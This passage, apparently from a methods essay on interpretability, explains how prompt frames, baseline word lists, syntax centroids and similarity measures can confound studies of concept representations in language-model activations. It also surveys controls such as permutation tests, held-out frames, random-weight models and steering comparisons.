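| Cosine of all features, same topic in different forms | 0.503 | 0.825 |
| Cosine of all features, different topics | 0.137 | 0.695 |

The cosines here come from the post's summary table and differ slightly from those in its running text. The author concludes that specialist features detect syntax, while the whole representation groups texts by topic.

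Both results can hold at once. For example, suppose two texts each have five features of weight 4 that are specific to their own form, and share 100 features of weight 2 that belong to the topic. The five strongest features of each text don't overlap, so their Jaccard similarity is 0. But the shared features contribute 400 to the dot product, and each text's squared length is 480, so the cosine is 0.83. A researcher who reports only one of these measures will miss either the shared topic features or the difference in the strongest features.

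The evidence for the author's two conclusions is weaker than the table suggests. Two sets of five specialists have a Jaccard similarity of 1/9, or 0.11, if they share one specialist, and 0.25 if they share two. An SAE for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 features, so an average of 0.15 is far more overlap than random choice would produce. The author compares this average with the 1.0 expected of perfect meaning detectors, which is a very demanding standard.

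The topic result has a lexical confound. For example, the social media category pairs "omg that's so funny", followed by emojis, with "omg thats so funny", so the two texts share most of their words as well as their meaning. Some of the "topics", such as formal and conversational English, are really styles. The grouping by topic appeared at every layer tested in GPT-2 but only at the final layer in Gemma, so a study using only a middle layer of Gemma would not have found it.

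The choice of similarity measure can also reverse comparisons between models. In a preprint, Cárdenas Piepereit measured how closely the middle layers of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 match in which texts they represent as similar, then repeated the test on untrained copies with random weights. Centred kernel alignment, a standard measure, was about 0.01 for the trained models and 0.81 for the untrained ones. A measure based only on nearest neighbours was 0.18 to 0.30 for the trained models and 0.05 to 0.06 for the untrained ones. Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the reversal to a few very large coordinates, which affect distances much more than the order of neighbours.

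### Subtracting the mean of each frame

In a crossed design, the most direct correction is to subtract each frame's own average:

1. For each frame f, average the activations over all C concepts. The result is h̄_f = (1/C) Σ_c h(c,f) = m + a_f.
2. Subtract this average from every activation in the frame. This gives h(c,f) − h̄_f = b_c + e_cf.
3. To get one vector per concept, average the results over the frames, which gives b_c.

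The first step works because the concept effects and the interactions both average to zero over the concepts in a frame. The subtraction therefore removes the overall mean and the frame effect exactly, and leaves the concept effect and the interaction.

In the earlier example, limestone and immigration had values of 7 and 5 in "X is" and 3 and 1 in "Tell me about X". Subtracting the frame averages, 6 and 2, gives limestone 1 and immigration −1 in both frames. If immigration's value in the second frame were 3 instead of 1, that frame's average would be 3, and both its values would become 0. The concepts would then differ in "X is" but not in "Tell me about X". This difference between frames is the interaction, which subtraction doesn't remove. Subtraction also doesn't remove the shared shift between formats that Scherbakov and colleagues measured.

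Subtracting each frame's average requires a crossed design, in which every noun appears in every frame. If all the abstract nouns are in "The idea of X is" and all the concrete ones are in "A piece of X is", each frame's average also includes the average effect of its nouns being abstract or concrete. Subtracting it removes the average difference between abstract and concrete nouns along with the frame effect. A researcher could then find no contrast and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent one.

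Subtraction also changes what a cosine means. The corrected vectors in a frame add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, the average pairwise cosine among C concepts is −1/(C − 1). With 100 concepts this is −0.01, which hardly matters, but with five it is −0.25. With two concepts, the corrected vectors are always exact opposites. Correcting "War is" and "Peace is" using only those two prompts gives a cosine of −1, but so does correcting "Limestone is" and "Copper is" the same way. If all the concepts in a frame are split into two equally large groups, the groups' average corrected vectors are also exact opposites, however the concepts are split.

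Schiekiera and colleagues avoid this problem because they average over 5,000 nouns. They read each noun's activations in four kinds of context: the question "What is the meaning of the word X?", the instructions for two word-association tasks, and 50 natural sentences. For each model, layer and kind of context, they subtracted the average over all the nouns before computing cosines. For the three fixed prompts, this is exactly the per-frame correction. For the natural sentences, each noun has its own 50 contexts, so the subtraction removes what the average sentence contributes but leaves anything typical of that noun's sentences.

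Subtracting the frame matters only for cosines and other measures that compare individual activations, because a difference of means in a crossed design already cancels the frame effects.

Researchers should not subtract the frame's average before running an SAE. The SAE's function σ is nonlinear, and it was trained on ordinary activations, so the features of a corrected activation are not the original features minus those of the frame. For Jaccard similarity, it is safer to run the SAE normally and then ignore features that are active for every concept in the frame. In Wu and colleagues' tool prompts, this would lower the similarity of two requests that share only these features from 0.82 to 0. However, it would leave only four features per request, which would make the measure very noisy.

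### Subtracting a mean over baseline words

With a single frame and only a few concepts, the researcher can estimate the frame's contribution from other words. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* does this with 100 baseline words in the frame "Tell me about {word}". The vector for a concept w is then

v_w = h(w,f) − (1/k) Σ_u h(u,f),

where the sum runs over the k baseline words u. In terms of the additive model,

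v_w = (b_w + e_wf) − (average of b_u + e_uf over the baseline words).

Subtracting the baseline list's mean activation in the same frame exactly cancels the overall mean and the frame effect, even if the study uses only one frame. The interaction between the concept and "Tell me about" remains, and a study with one frame cannot separate it from the concept effect. The subtraction also removes the average concept effect of the baseline list, so each vector represents the difference between its concept and that average.

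Most of the 100 baseline words in this study are concrete plural nouns, such as "desks", "jackets" and "gondolas". Only 10 to 15 are clearly abstract, depending on where one draws the line. Suppose abstract nouns have an abstractness coordinate of 1 and concrete nouns have −1, and each noun also has a component of length 2 in a direction of its own. If 12 of the baseline words are abstract, the average abstractness is −0.76. Subtracting this average leaves abstract nouns at 1.76 and concrete nouns at −0.24. If the nouns' own components roughly average out across the list, the cosines between two nouns of the same kind are as follows.

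| Baseline list | Two abstract nouns | Two concrete nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Half abstract, half concrete | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 12 abstract, 88 concrete | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| All abstract | 0.00 | 0.50 |

The activations are the same in all three rows. A researcher using the second list would find that abstract nouns form a cluster and concrete nouns don't, while one using the third list would find the reverse.

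In the second row, the vectors for abstract nouns are also about 32% longer than those for concrete nouns. This could affect the study's main experiment, which adds a concept's vector to the activations of Claude Opus 4.1 and asks the model whether it notices an injected thought. The model did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". Since the injection multiplies each vector by a fixed strength, longer vectors would give abstract nouns a stronger injection, which could explain this result. Repeating the experiment with a balanced list, or with vectors scaled to equal length, would test this.

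The same study makes vectors for famous people, countries and verbs. If the baseline is a list of common nouns, the vector for "Albert Einstein" contains whatever distinguishes names from common nouns, as well as anything specific to Einstein. The vectors for two scientists could then look similar mainly because both come from names.

The kind of baseline words matters more than the number. The average of k baseline words still has a leftover concept part, and subtracting it shifts every vector by the same amount. If the concepts are unrelated and the concept parts of their vectors are equally long, this shift raises the cosine between them from 0 to 1/(k + 1), or about 0.09 with ten words and 0.01 with 100. Adding more words of the same kind reduces this random error but not the bias from using that kind.

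For a contrast between two groups, a sensible baseline has equal numbers of words from each group, matched on the properties in the previous section, and excludes the words under test. The baseline cancels in the difference between two concept vectors, v_w − v_u, so a conclusion that changes with the choice of baseline words must come from a measure on the individual vectors, such as their cosines or lengths.

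### Removing a syntax or meaning centroid

Natural sentences have no fixed frame to average over, but they share grammatical structures, which Acevedo and colleagues used instead. They had language models write 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words in 96 patterns of word classes. For example, "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars" both follow the pattern pronoun, modal verb, adverb, verb, determiner, plural noun.

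For each sentence X, one study averaged the activations of other sentences with the same pattern to get a syntax centroid S. It also translated each sentence into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish and averaged the activations of the six translations to get a meaning centroid T. The translations share a meaning but differ in vocabulary and often in structure, so the average should mostly keep the meaning.

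They removed only the part of X that lies along the centroid S, which leaves X − (X·S / S·S) S, rather than subtracting the centroid itself. Li and Kim did the same with their probe directions.

Removing the direction of a vector and subtracting the vector itself can give very different results. Suppose that at some layer a sentence and its paraphrase have the unrelated activations X = (3, 0, 0) and P = (0, 3, 0), and a translation has the activation t = (0, 0, 6). X and P are both orthogonal to t, so removing that direction leaves their cosine at 0. Subtracting t gives (3, 0, −6) and (0, 3, −6), whose cosine is 36/45, or 0.8, entirely because both now contain −t. Acevedo and colleagues found this effect when they subtracted Spanish translations from English paraphrases, and they explain it the same way.

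Subtracting a frame's own average avoids this error because every activation in the frame contains m + a_f in full. The activations may not contain all of a centroid built from different texts. However, removing a direction can also delete the contrast between concepts. If the centroid is (10, 0) and two concepts have the activations (11, 2) and (9, 2), subtracting the centroid leaves (1, 2) and (−1, 2), while removing its direction leaves (0, 2) for both.

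The researchers tested the corrected activations in two ways. First, they used a linear classifier to identify which of the 96 patterns a sentence followed. Second, they ranked all the paraphrases by cosine similarity to each sentence and counted how often the right one was in the top three. The table gives the best result over all layers, with pattern accuracy first and paraphrase recall second.

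| Removed from each sentence | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Its syntax centroid | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Its meaning centroid | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| A random syntax centroid | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |
| A random meaning centroid | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |

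Removing the syntax centroid cut pattern accuracy from 0.85 to 0.10, while removing the meaning centroid left it unchanged. The drop is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had to know each sentence's pattern to choose which syntax centroid to remove. The correction therefore removed exactly the evidence for the right answer and left the evidence for the other 95. They also trained the classifier on uncorrected sentences, and one trained on corrected sentences might still find the pattern. These results show that the syntax centroid contains a lot of syntactic information, but not that removing it leaves none.

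How much removing syntax affects meaning depends on the measure. On the nearest-neighbour score, removing the syntax centroid made sentences and their paraphrases significantly less similar, especially in the middle layers, and removing a random syntax centroid had a smaller effect. Removing the meaning centroid barely changed the similarity of syntax twins. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that structure contains information that meaning depends on, such as which noun comes before the verb. A syntax centroid can also contain meaning itself, since every sentence in the pattern above has a modal verb and is therefore about what someone can, must or should do.

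Yet paraphrase recall rose when they removed the syntax centroid, from 0.85 to 0.90 in DeepSeek-V3 and from 0.55 to 0.64 in Gemma. Recall only requires the right paraphrase to rank above the others, while the neighbour score requires the whole pattern of neighbours to match. The paraphrases differ in structure from the originals by design, so structure mostly makes the right paraphrase harder to find. The procedure, as the paper describes it, also removed the syntax centroid from the originals but not from their paraphrases, and this unequal treatment may explain some of the fall in the neighbour score. The recall figures come from single runs with no estimate of error, but recall rose in all three models.

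The neighbour result is a reason for caution when contrasting concepts. If one side of the contrast tends to use certain structures, removing the syntax centroids may also remove part of the concept. Fixed frames with a crossed design avoid this, because every concept appears in the same structures and the researcher can subtract the average without estimating what syntax contributes. The centroids together also account for at most about 40% of the activation's squared length in the middle layers, even after the researchers had subtracted the overall average.

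### Normalising within clusters

Sometimes the researcher doesn't know which property of the prompts causes the unwanted difference. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to find such properties automatically, for probes trained without labels to detect a model's knowledge. With film reviews, for example, each review appears in two prompts, one ending with the claim that the review is positive and the other with the claim that it is negative, so one prompt in each pair is true. The probe is meant to find a direction that separates the true prompts from the false ones, but it can easily find some other prominent property instead.

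The method groups the pairs into clusters with similar activations. It then corrects the positive prompts in each cluster c by

h̃⁺ = (h⁺ − μ_c⁺) / σ_c⁺,

where μ_c⁺ and σ_c⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive prompts in that cluster, taken separately for each coordinate. It does the same for the negative prompts. This removes the average difference between clusters, including any effect that the unwanted property has on the words "positive" and "negative". An interaction between that property and truth itself remains.

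Laurito and colleagues tested normalising within clusters by adding one random word to the end of half the prompts and another to the rest. In Mistral 7B, two unsupervised probes had near-chance accuracies of 0.53 and 0.51 with the whole dataset normalised together. Normalising within clusters raised these to 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a probe trained with labels. When the prompts instead included a fictional character's opinion, one probe improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the other only from 0.68 to 0.69.

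The probes were still sensitive to the prompt template with this method. On a set of true and false claims, the second probe scored 0.66 with a plain template and 0.79 with instructions to interpret each claim literally, both with and without clustering. Each probe had only one template, so its data contained no frame differences for clustering to remove. The template changed how well the probe could find truth, which is an interaction in the additive model.

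Clustering also risks deleting the concept. Laurito and colleagues guard against this by clustering the average of each pair, which cancels the difference between the true and false versions. A list of abstract and concrete nouns has no such pairs, so the clusters could easily follow abstractness, and the correction would then remove the contrast. Researchers who wrote their own frames can avoid this risk by subtracting each frame's average directly, since they already know which prompts share a frame.

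## Controls that show what the frame alone would produce

Matching the prompts and subtracting the frame make a concept contrast cleaner, but the researcher still needs to know what score the same procedure would give if there were no concept to find. A content-free control measures that score by running the same analysis on labels, words or directions that carry no information about the concept. The score can be well above zero, as it was when Cowley and colleagues shuffled their labels.

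The controls that take the least work need only the prompt text or activations the researcher has already recorded. Others require new prompts or a second model, and those that take the most work change the model's activations while it runs.

### Text-only baselines

The easiest control to run is the kind of classifier described earlier, which uses only word counts, character sequences or length. If it does as well as the probe on activations, the probe's score is not evidence of anything beyond the text's surface features.

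Feng, Shafiei and colleagues (2026), in *When Respondents Are Scarce*, measured how much of a structure in meaning survives without its wording. They studied a questionnaire of 38 items meant to measure nine constructs. They compared the items using a text-embedding model, which turns each sentence into one vector, so the results don't directly describe a language model's internal activations. Their measure of structure was

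contrast = (mean similarity within constructs − mean similarity between constructs) / (standard deviation of all similarities).

The original items scored 1.056. The researchers then recalculated the contrast in four ways. The surface features were shared words and character sequences, shared openings, and length.

| Similarities used | Share of the original contrast |
|---|---|
| Predicted from surface features alone | 82.9% |
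| After deleting words found in at least half the items | 85.1% |
| From 30 paraphrases per item, with the questionnaire's stock phrases banned | 83.7% |
| After statistically removing the surface features | 63.3% |

Items about the same construct tend to share vocabulary, so wording and meaning predict many of the same similarities. This is how the first row, taken alone, can suggest that wording explains nearly everything while the third suggests that it hardly matters. The last row is the most cautious estimate, but the adjustment also removes any meaning that goes with the surface features and misses cues that aren't on the list.

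Results also varied widely between constructs, which the overall figures don't show. After paraphrasing, one construct kept only 23.9% of its contrast, while another's contrast rose to 135.1% of its original size. A study of concepts should therefore report this kind of control for each concept as well as on average.

### Random splits within one category

To see how much two sets of nouns differ by chance, the researcher randomly splits the abstract nouns in half and runs the whole analysis on the two halves, keeping every frame. The researcher repeats this a few hundred times and does the same with the concrete nouns to get a range of chance differences. If the difference between abstract and concrete nouns falls inside that range, the study has no evidence of a contrast.

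Two random halves of the same category differ because their nouns have different averages. If V is the mean squared distance of a noun's concept effect from its category's average, the expected squared distance between two groups of n nouns is 2V/n. With V = 4 and ten nouns per group, this is 0.8, so the groups are about 0.9 apart. The comparison between categories must use groups of the same size. Twenty abstract and twenty concrete nouns would have an expected squared distance of only 0.4 by chance, so the researcher should draw ten of each.

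Random splits can also show how stable a direction is. The researcher randomly splits the samples on each side of the contrast in half, computes one direction from each half, and takes the cosine between the two directions. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that vectors computed from 5 to 30 samples of one prompt type varied too much to separate the effect of prompt type from noise. With 200 to 500 samples, the cosine between vectors was over 0.99. This slightly overstates the agreement, because each dataset had only 1,000 samples, so two draws of 500 would share at least half their samples on average.

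Random splits cannot detect a confound between the categories. If every abstract noun ends in "-tion", so does every noun in both halves.

### Permuted labels

In a permutation test, the researcher shuffles the labels "abstract" and "concrete" among the nouns and repeats the analysis, usually thousands of times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + number of shuffles).

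A large p-value counts against the claim because it means that arbitrary groups of the same nouns often do equally well. Small sets limit how low the p-value can go. With three nouns on each side, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect result has a one-sided p-value of 0.05.

A noun must keep the same shuffled label in every frame. If the researcher shuffles each frame separately, a noun counts as abstract in some frames and concrete in others, so much of its contribution cancels. With ten frames and little interaction between nouns and frames, the chance differences are then about √10, or 3.2, times too small, and ordinary variation between nouns looks significant. Each shuffle must also repeat every choice the researcher made with the real labels, such as picking the layer with the best score.

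In *SAFE-Dict*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used shuffled labels as a control in a study of models that operate robots from pictures and written instructions. They computed a direction for each of several concepts, such as "knife" and "towel", and took the ten new examples with the strongest response to each direction. On average, 88% of these examples matched the concept, compared with 31% when they reassigned the concept labels at random and 26% when they used random directions. The directions clearly beat both controls, but the 88% should be judged against a baseline of about 30% rather than zero.

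A permutation test can distinguish a real grouping from chance, but it can't show whether the grouping comes from the concept or a confound, because shuffling breaks the link to both. In the questionnaire study, Feng and colleagues found that similarities predicted from surface features alone also passed the permutation test, with p below 0.001.

### Control tasks and computed directions

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from its own ability to memorise. A part-of-speech probe learns to label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Their control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Because these labels follow no rule, a probe can get them right only by memorising each word's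 label.

Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe that scores 97% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 5 points. They found that popular probes for ELMo, an early language model, were not selective.

A difference-of-means direction has no training stage, so this criticism might seem not to apply. But the direction is built from the average activations of particular nouns, and it can recognise those nouns again. The adapted control assigns each noun at random to one of two groups, computes the direction between the groups in some frames, and scores the same nouns in a new frame. If the concept effects spread evenly over k dimensions, each group has n nouns and there is no interaction, the expected AUROC is roughly

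Φ(√(k/n)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With k = 50, this gives 0.99 for ten nouns per group and 0.76 for a hundred, although the groups mean nothing. A study with ten abstract and ten concrete nouns could therefore report near-perfect transfer to a new frame without having found abstractness. For new nouns, the expected AUROC is 0.5.

The same random groups give a baseline for the other measures, such as the length of the direction or the difference in Jaccard similarity. Selectivity is less useful here because it was designed to compare probes that differ in their capacity to memorise, and a difference of means has no capacity setting to adjust.

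### Frames left out of the analysis

In a better test of transfer, the researcher sets aside some frames and some nouns from each side, computes the direction from the rest, and scores only the held-out nouns in the held-out frames. Repeating this with different sets left out lets every noun and frame serve as a test. If the AUROC is high in the original frames but near 0.5 in the held-out ones, the direction depends on the frames that produced it.

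Researchers should calculate the AUROC separately within each frame, because a frame can raise or lower all its scores together. The new frames should also have a different grammatical structure, since generalizing from "X is" to "X was" is very weak evidence of transfer.

This test can't rule out a confound that comes with the nouns. Changing the frame doesn't change how many of the abstract nouns have an ending such as "-ity", and the ending is probably just as common among the new abstract nouns. A failure is also ambiguous, because the new frame's last token may carry little information about the concept.

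### Unrelated and invented words

If the two sides of a contrast have different frames, the researcher can fill both with the same nouns, either real ones unrelated to the concepts or invented ones such as "blicket" and "dax". In the earlier example, the frames accounted for 36 of the 40 units of squared distance between the abstract and concrete prompts. With the control nouns, the squared distance would still be about 36, so only about a tenth of the original separation could come from the concepts.

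In a crossed design, using the same words on both sides would give a difference of exactly zero, so the control needs two lists that differ in the suspected confound but not in the concept. For example, "tin" and "polyethylene" are both concrete, so a direction for abstractness shouldn't separate short names of materials from long ones. If it does, it responds to length or something correlated with length, such as frequency.

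Invented words remove most information about meaning, but English readers would still guess that "blickity" is a quality and that "a piece of dax" is a piece of some material. A model may infer similar meanings, so a difference in activations between "blickity" and "blicket" could come from the spelling or from an inferred meaning. Invented words also tend to split into more tokens than real ones, so token counts need to be matched too.

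Testing a frame with invented words can miss interactions between the frame and a real word's meaning. "She weighed the justice" is odd because justice is abstract, while "She weighed the dax" sounds fine. A frame can therefore pass the test with invented words and still produce a false contrast when filled with real ones.

### A model with random weights

The researcher can run the same prompts through a few untrained copies of the model, each with the same architecture and tokenizer but different random weights, to get a range of scores. If the contrast is as strong in these copies as in the trained model, it is not evidence of anything the model learned.

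A network with random weights still carries information about the text. Each token has its own random vector, and attention mixes these vectors, so prompts that share words tend to have similar activations. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More than Translation Does*, Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman (2018) found that a randomly initialised network did strikingly well on grammatical probing tasks. This strong performance disappeared when the probe had less training data, which suggests that the probe had been memorising words.

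An SAE made for the trained model doesn't fit an untrained model's activations, so measuring features in the untrained model requires a new SAE, which takes extra compute. The new SAE may still find interpretable features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues found that SAEs for random and trained models received similar interpretability scores.

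A stronger contrast in a trained model than in an untrained one shows that training matters. But training also teaches a model which words are common and which endings go together, so this control can't rule out confounds learned in training. The result can also depend on the measure, as in Cárdenas Piepereit's comparison of trained and untrained models.

### One concept in two frames, two concepts in one frame

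A crossed design lets the researcher directly compare the sizes of the concept effect and the frame effect. The researcher subtracts the overall mean from every activation, then measures the cosine between activations for the same concept in different frames and between activations for different concepts in the same frame.

Let A, B and E be the average squared lengths of the frame effects, the concept effects and the interactions. If different frames and different concepts have effects at right angles, the cosines are approximately

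same concept, different frames: B / (A + B + E)

different concepts, same frame: A / (A + B + E).

In the table, one case (B = 6, A = 3, E = 1) supports the concept, and another (B = 1, A = 8, E = 1) supports the frame.

| | Supports the concept: same frame | Supports the concept: different frames | Supports the frame: same frame | Supports the frame: different frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same concept | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
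| Different concepts | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 |

In the first case, the original "limestone" is more similar to "limestone" in a new frame than to "immigration" in the original frame. In the second, changing the frame matters much more than changing the noun.

Leaving in the overall mean makes the difference much harder to see. If the mean has a squared length of 90, the cosines of 0.60 and 0.30 become 0.96 and 0.93, and even pairs with different concepts and different frames have a cosine of 0.90. Researchers should always report the cosine for these pairs, because it shows how much similarity comes from neither the concept nor the frame.

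Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors gave a result like the second case. Such a result means that the concept part is small, not that it is absent. Even a very small part can identify the concept, as in Wu and colleagues' tool experiments.

A weakness of a result like the first case is that the two prompts share a word as well as a concept. Using synonyms or translations in the second frame removes most of that overlap. For a claim about abstractness, the researcher should also compare pairs of words from the same category with pairs from different categories, putting the two words in each pair in different frames. This is necessary because "limestone" can be stable across frames without resembling other concrete nouns.

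Wen and colleagues tested whether their robot-control directions depended on phrasing. They wrote instructions from several families of templates, such as "pick up the knife and" and "interact with the knife by", and computed a new direction for each concept from each family. Directions for the same concept from different templates had substantially higher cosine similarities than directions for different concepts from the same template. They conclude that the directions mostly reflect the concept rather than the phrasing.

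The result is evidence for the concept, but every template contains the concept's own word, so the directions could represent the word "knife" as much as the idea of a knife. The directions are also harder to interpret because each is a first principal component, the direction in which the activations for one concept vary most. If the researcher subtracts the concept's average activation first, the component describes how the sentences about knives differ from one another. Otherwise, it is usually close to the average activation, which includes the overall mean and the frame.

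Wen and colleagues also tested two template families for building their safety system, which weakens the directions for dangerous concepts while the robot's model runs. Harmful instructions succeeded 8.1% of the time with one family and 8.7% with the other, while success on ordinary tasks was 75.6% and 74.9%. The similar results are encouraging, but the ordinary-task figures are puzzling because they are described as coming from a benchmark on which the protected model otherwise scores 59.2% and the unprotected model 66.5%.

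### Steering across prompt types and templates

A model may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations, so the most demanding tests change the activations and measure the output. The researcher computes a direction from prompts in one frame and adds it to the activations while the model processes a prompt in another. The controls are directions for other concepts, built from the same frames, and random vectors of the same length. If a direction for a different concept has the same effect, the effect probably comes from the frame or something else the directions share.

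Braun and colleagues compared steering vectors from seven types of prompt, using the chat version of Llama 2 7B and 36 datasets of two-choice questions about an AI assistant's behaviour and personality. The prompt types differed in whether they already included the answer, whether an instruction encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, and whether five worked examples came first. For each prompt type and dataset, they computed a difference of means from 250 samples, added it at layer 13, and measured how far the model's scores moved towards the answer that showed the behaviour. The test questions always had the same format.

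Vectors from the same samples but different prompt types had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Too few samples can't explain the low values, because vectors from a single prompt type had similarities above 0.99 with about the same number of samples. Yet vectors from every prompt type moved the answers in the intended direction on average. No prompt type clearly did best, and their effects were correlated across datasets.

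The average effect doesn't show that the vector moved the answer the wrong way on about a third of the test questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested transfer between templates more directly. The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms, plurals and capital cities, with eight templates for each and six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its function vectors are differences of means over whole activations, unlike the sums of selected heads' outputs in Opiełka and colleagues' work. One average came from prompts with 15 correct examples of the task and the other from prompts with 15 incorrect ones. These are the accuracies for some of the tasks in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B:

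| Task | Same template | Other templates |
|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.738 | 0.744 |
| Plural | 0.845 | 0.887 |
| Country to capital | 0.665 | 0.632 |
| Past tense | 0.892 | 0.793 |
| English to Spanish | 0.833 | 0.656 |

Accuracy barely fell on most tasks, and it did not detectably depend on whether the two templates had the same style, such as a question ("What is the antonym of X?") or a function call ("antonym(X) ="). In a statistical model of transfer accuracy, the task alone explained 40% to 59% of the variation, and the cosine between the two templates' vectors added at most 1.1 percentage points. Many pairs of vectors with cosines above 0.80 transferred poorly.

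Every template contains a keyword for its task, such as "antonym" or "capital", so the test prompt already specifies the task. Steering also worked best on tasks that the model could do without it. The vector may partly convey something more general, such as giving a short, direct answer. Adding the plural vector to past-tense prompts would test this. Nadaf also reports the best accuracy over all the layers and steering strengths tried, which tends to inflate the figures.

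Nadaf's templates probably differ from one another less than Opiełka and colleagues' formats did. Nadaf's examples all ask for an open answer, so the model has to produce the same kind of next word in each. Transfer can therefore be good between open templates and still be poor between open questions and multiple choice.

### Whether similar effects imply a shared concept

Two vectors can point in very different directions and have the same effect, because the output depends on only part of each vector. Suppose a small change v to the activation changes the output by g · v, where g is the direction the output is most sensitive to. If g is (1, 0, 0), the vectors (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3) both have an effect of 1, although their cosine similarity is 0.1. The 3s could come from the prompt types.

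Low cosines therefore do not rule out a shared concept, and Braun and colleagues' results fit this explanation well. But low cosines are evidence against calling any one of the vectors the direction of the concept. If two equally long vectors have a cosine of 0.07, the part they share may make up only 7% of each one's squared length. A researcher who compares concepts by the angles between such vectors would largely be comparing prompt types.

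Similar effects are weaker evidence for a shared concept than they seem, because the two vectors in the example need only share a component along g, which may only favour certain answer words. The correlation across datasets may also arise because some sets of questions are easy to shift with almost any vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mainly on the dataset. Testing each behaviour's vector on the other behaviours' questions would show how specific the effects are.

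Nadaf's results give some reason to think that the vectors do more than make particular answer words more likely. Multiplying the function vectors by the model's output matrix gave mostly incoherent top-scoring tokens, even for tasks with over 90% accuracy. The vectors also worked best in early layers, which leaves many later layers to turn them into an answer.

Vectors that start out different could lead to the same state later in the model. A researcher can test this by adding each vector at an early layer, recording how it changes the activation at a later one, and taking the cosine between the changes. Suppose vectors for one concept, taken from different frames, start with a cosine of 0.1 and produce changes with a cosine of 0.9. That would be good evidence of a shared representation if the changes for different concepts remain dissimilar. If those changes are just as similar, the similarity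 probably comes from the format of the answer.

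## How many frames a claim needs

Suppose a researcher finds a clear contrast in activations between 100 abstract and 100 concrete nouns, all in the frame "X is". The variation among the nouns shows how much the result might change with other nouns, but a single frame doesn't show how much it might change with other frames. The result therefore supports only a claim about abstract and concrete nouns in "X is". A claim about the concepts needs several frames, and how many depends on how much the contrast varies from frame to frame.

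### Frames as a sample

Psychologists had the same problem with words. In 1973, Herbert Clark pointed out that experimenters often tested people on a few dozen words but calculated uncertainty only from differences among the people. Their statistics showed only that an effect would probably recur with new participants who saw the same words. Clark called this the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. The experimenters wanted to draw conclusions about words in general, but they treated the words they tested as the only ones of interest (a fixed factor) rather than as a sample (a random factor).

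Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, formalised the argument with mixed models, which estimate variation among participants and among stimuli together. They showed that ignoring either source of variation can substantially bias an analysis. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments with no real effect and found that, in extreme cases, standard tests gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

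Adding nouns or test items doesn't make up for having too few frames. In *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* (2017), Judd, Westfall and Kenny calculated the chance of detecting a medium-sized effect with 8 or 32 stimuli and up to 4,096 participants. When the stimuli were few or varied a lot, this chance levelled off well below 1 as the number of participants grew. In an activation study, nouns or test items correspond to participants, and frames correspond to stimuli. If the contrast varies between frames with a standard deviation of 1, a study with one frame has a standard error of at least 1, even with a million nouns.

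A whole literature can depend on one set of stimuli. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* gives the example of the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make riskier decisions than individuals. Almost all of the research on it used the same set, which later turned out to be highly unrepresentative.

Frames are not literally a random sample, because researchers write them and no complete list exists to draw from. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, raises this objection to the work on stimuli in psychology. It argues that researchers should choose stimuli to ensure that an effect occurs for the hypothesised reason, and that this goal changes how many stimuli they need and how they should analyse them. The objection is a good reason to reject frames such as "She weighed the X" before counting frames. But several well-chosen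 frames can still give different results, so the researcher has to measure that variation too. The resulting uncertainty estimate applies only to frames like those in the study.

### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory in the 1960s and 1970s for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices, such as which examiner marks an essay. The object of measurement is what a study compares, and a facet is any choice that could reasonably have been different. The theory divides the variance of the scores among the object, the facets and their interactions.

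Suppose model P scores 0.70 in one frame and 0.80 in another, while model Q scores 0.60 and 0.70. The second frame raises both scores by 0.10, so the difference between the models is unchanged. If Q instead scores 0.90 in the second frame, the order reverses. This interaction between model and frame makes a comparison in only one frame unreliable.

Noël gives the reliability of a comparison that averages over k frames and n items as

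G(k,n) = σ_m² / (σ_m² + σ_mf²/k + σ_mi²/n + σ_res²/(kn)).

Here σ_m² is the variance among objects, σ_mf² the object-frame interaction, σ_mi² the object-item interaction, and σ_res² the residual. G is close to 1 when differences among the averaged scores come almost entirely from the objects. The formula omits the frame's own effect because it shifts every object equally. A researcher who wants to report a level, such as "this model scores 0.75", needs a stricter coefficient that includes that effect.

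Suppose the four variances are 1, 2, 0.1 and 1, in the order above.

| Frames | Items | Denominator | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 + 2 + 0.01 + 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 + 2 + 0.0001 + 0.001 | 0.33 |
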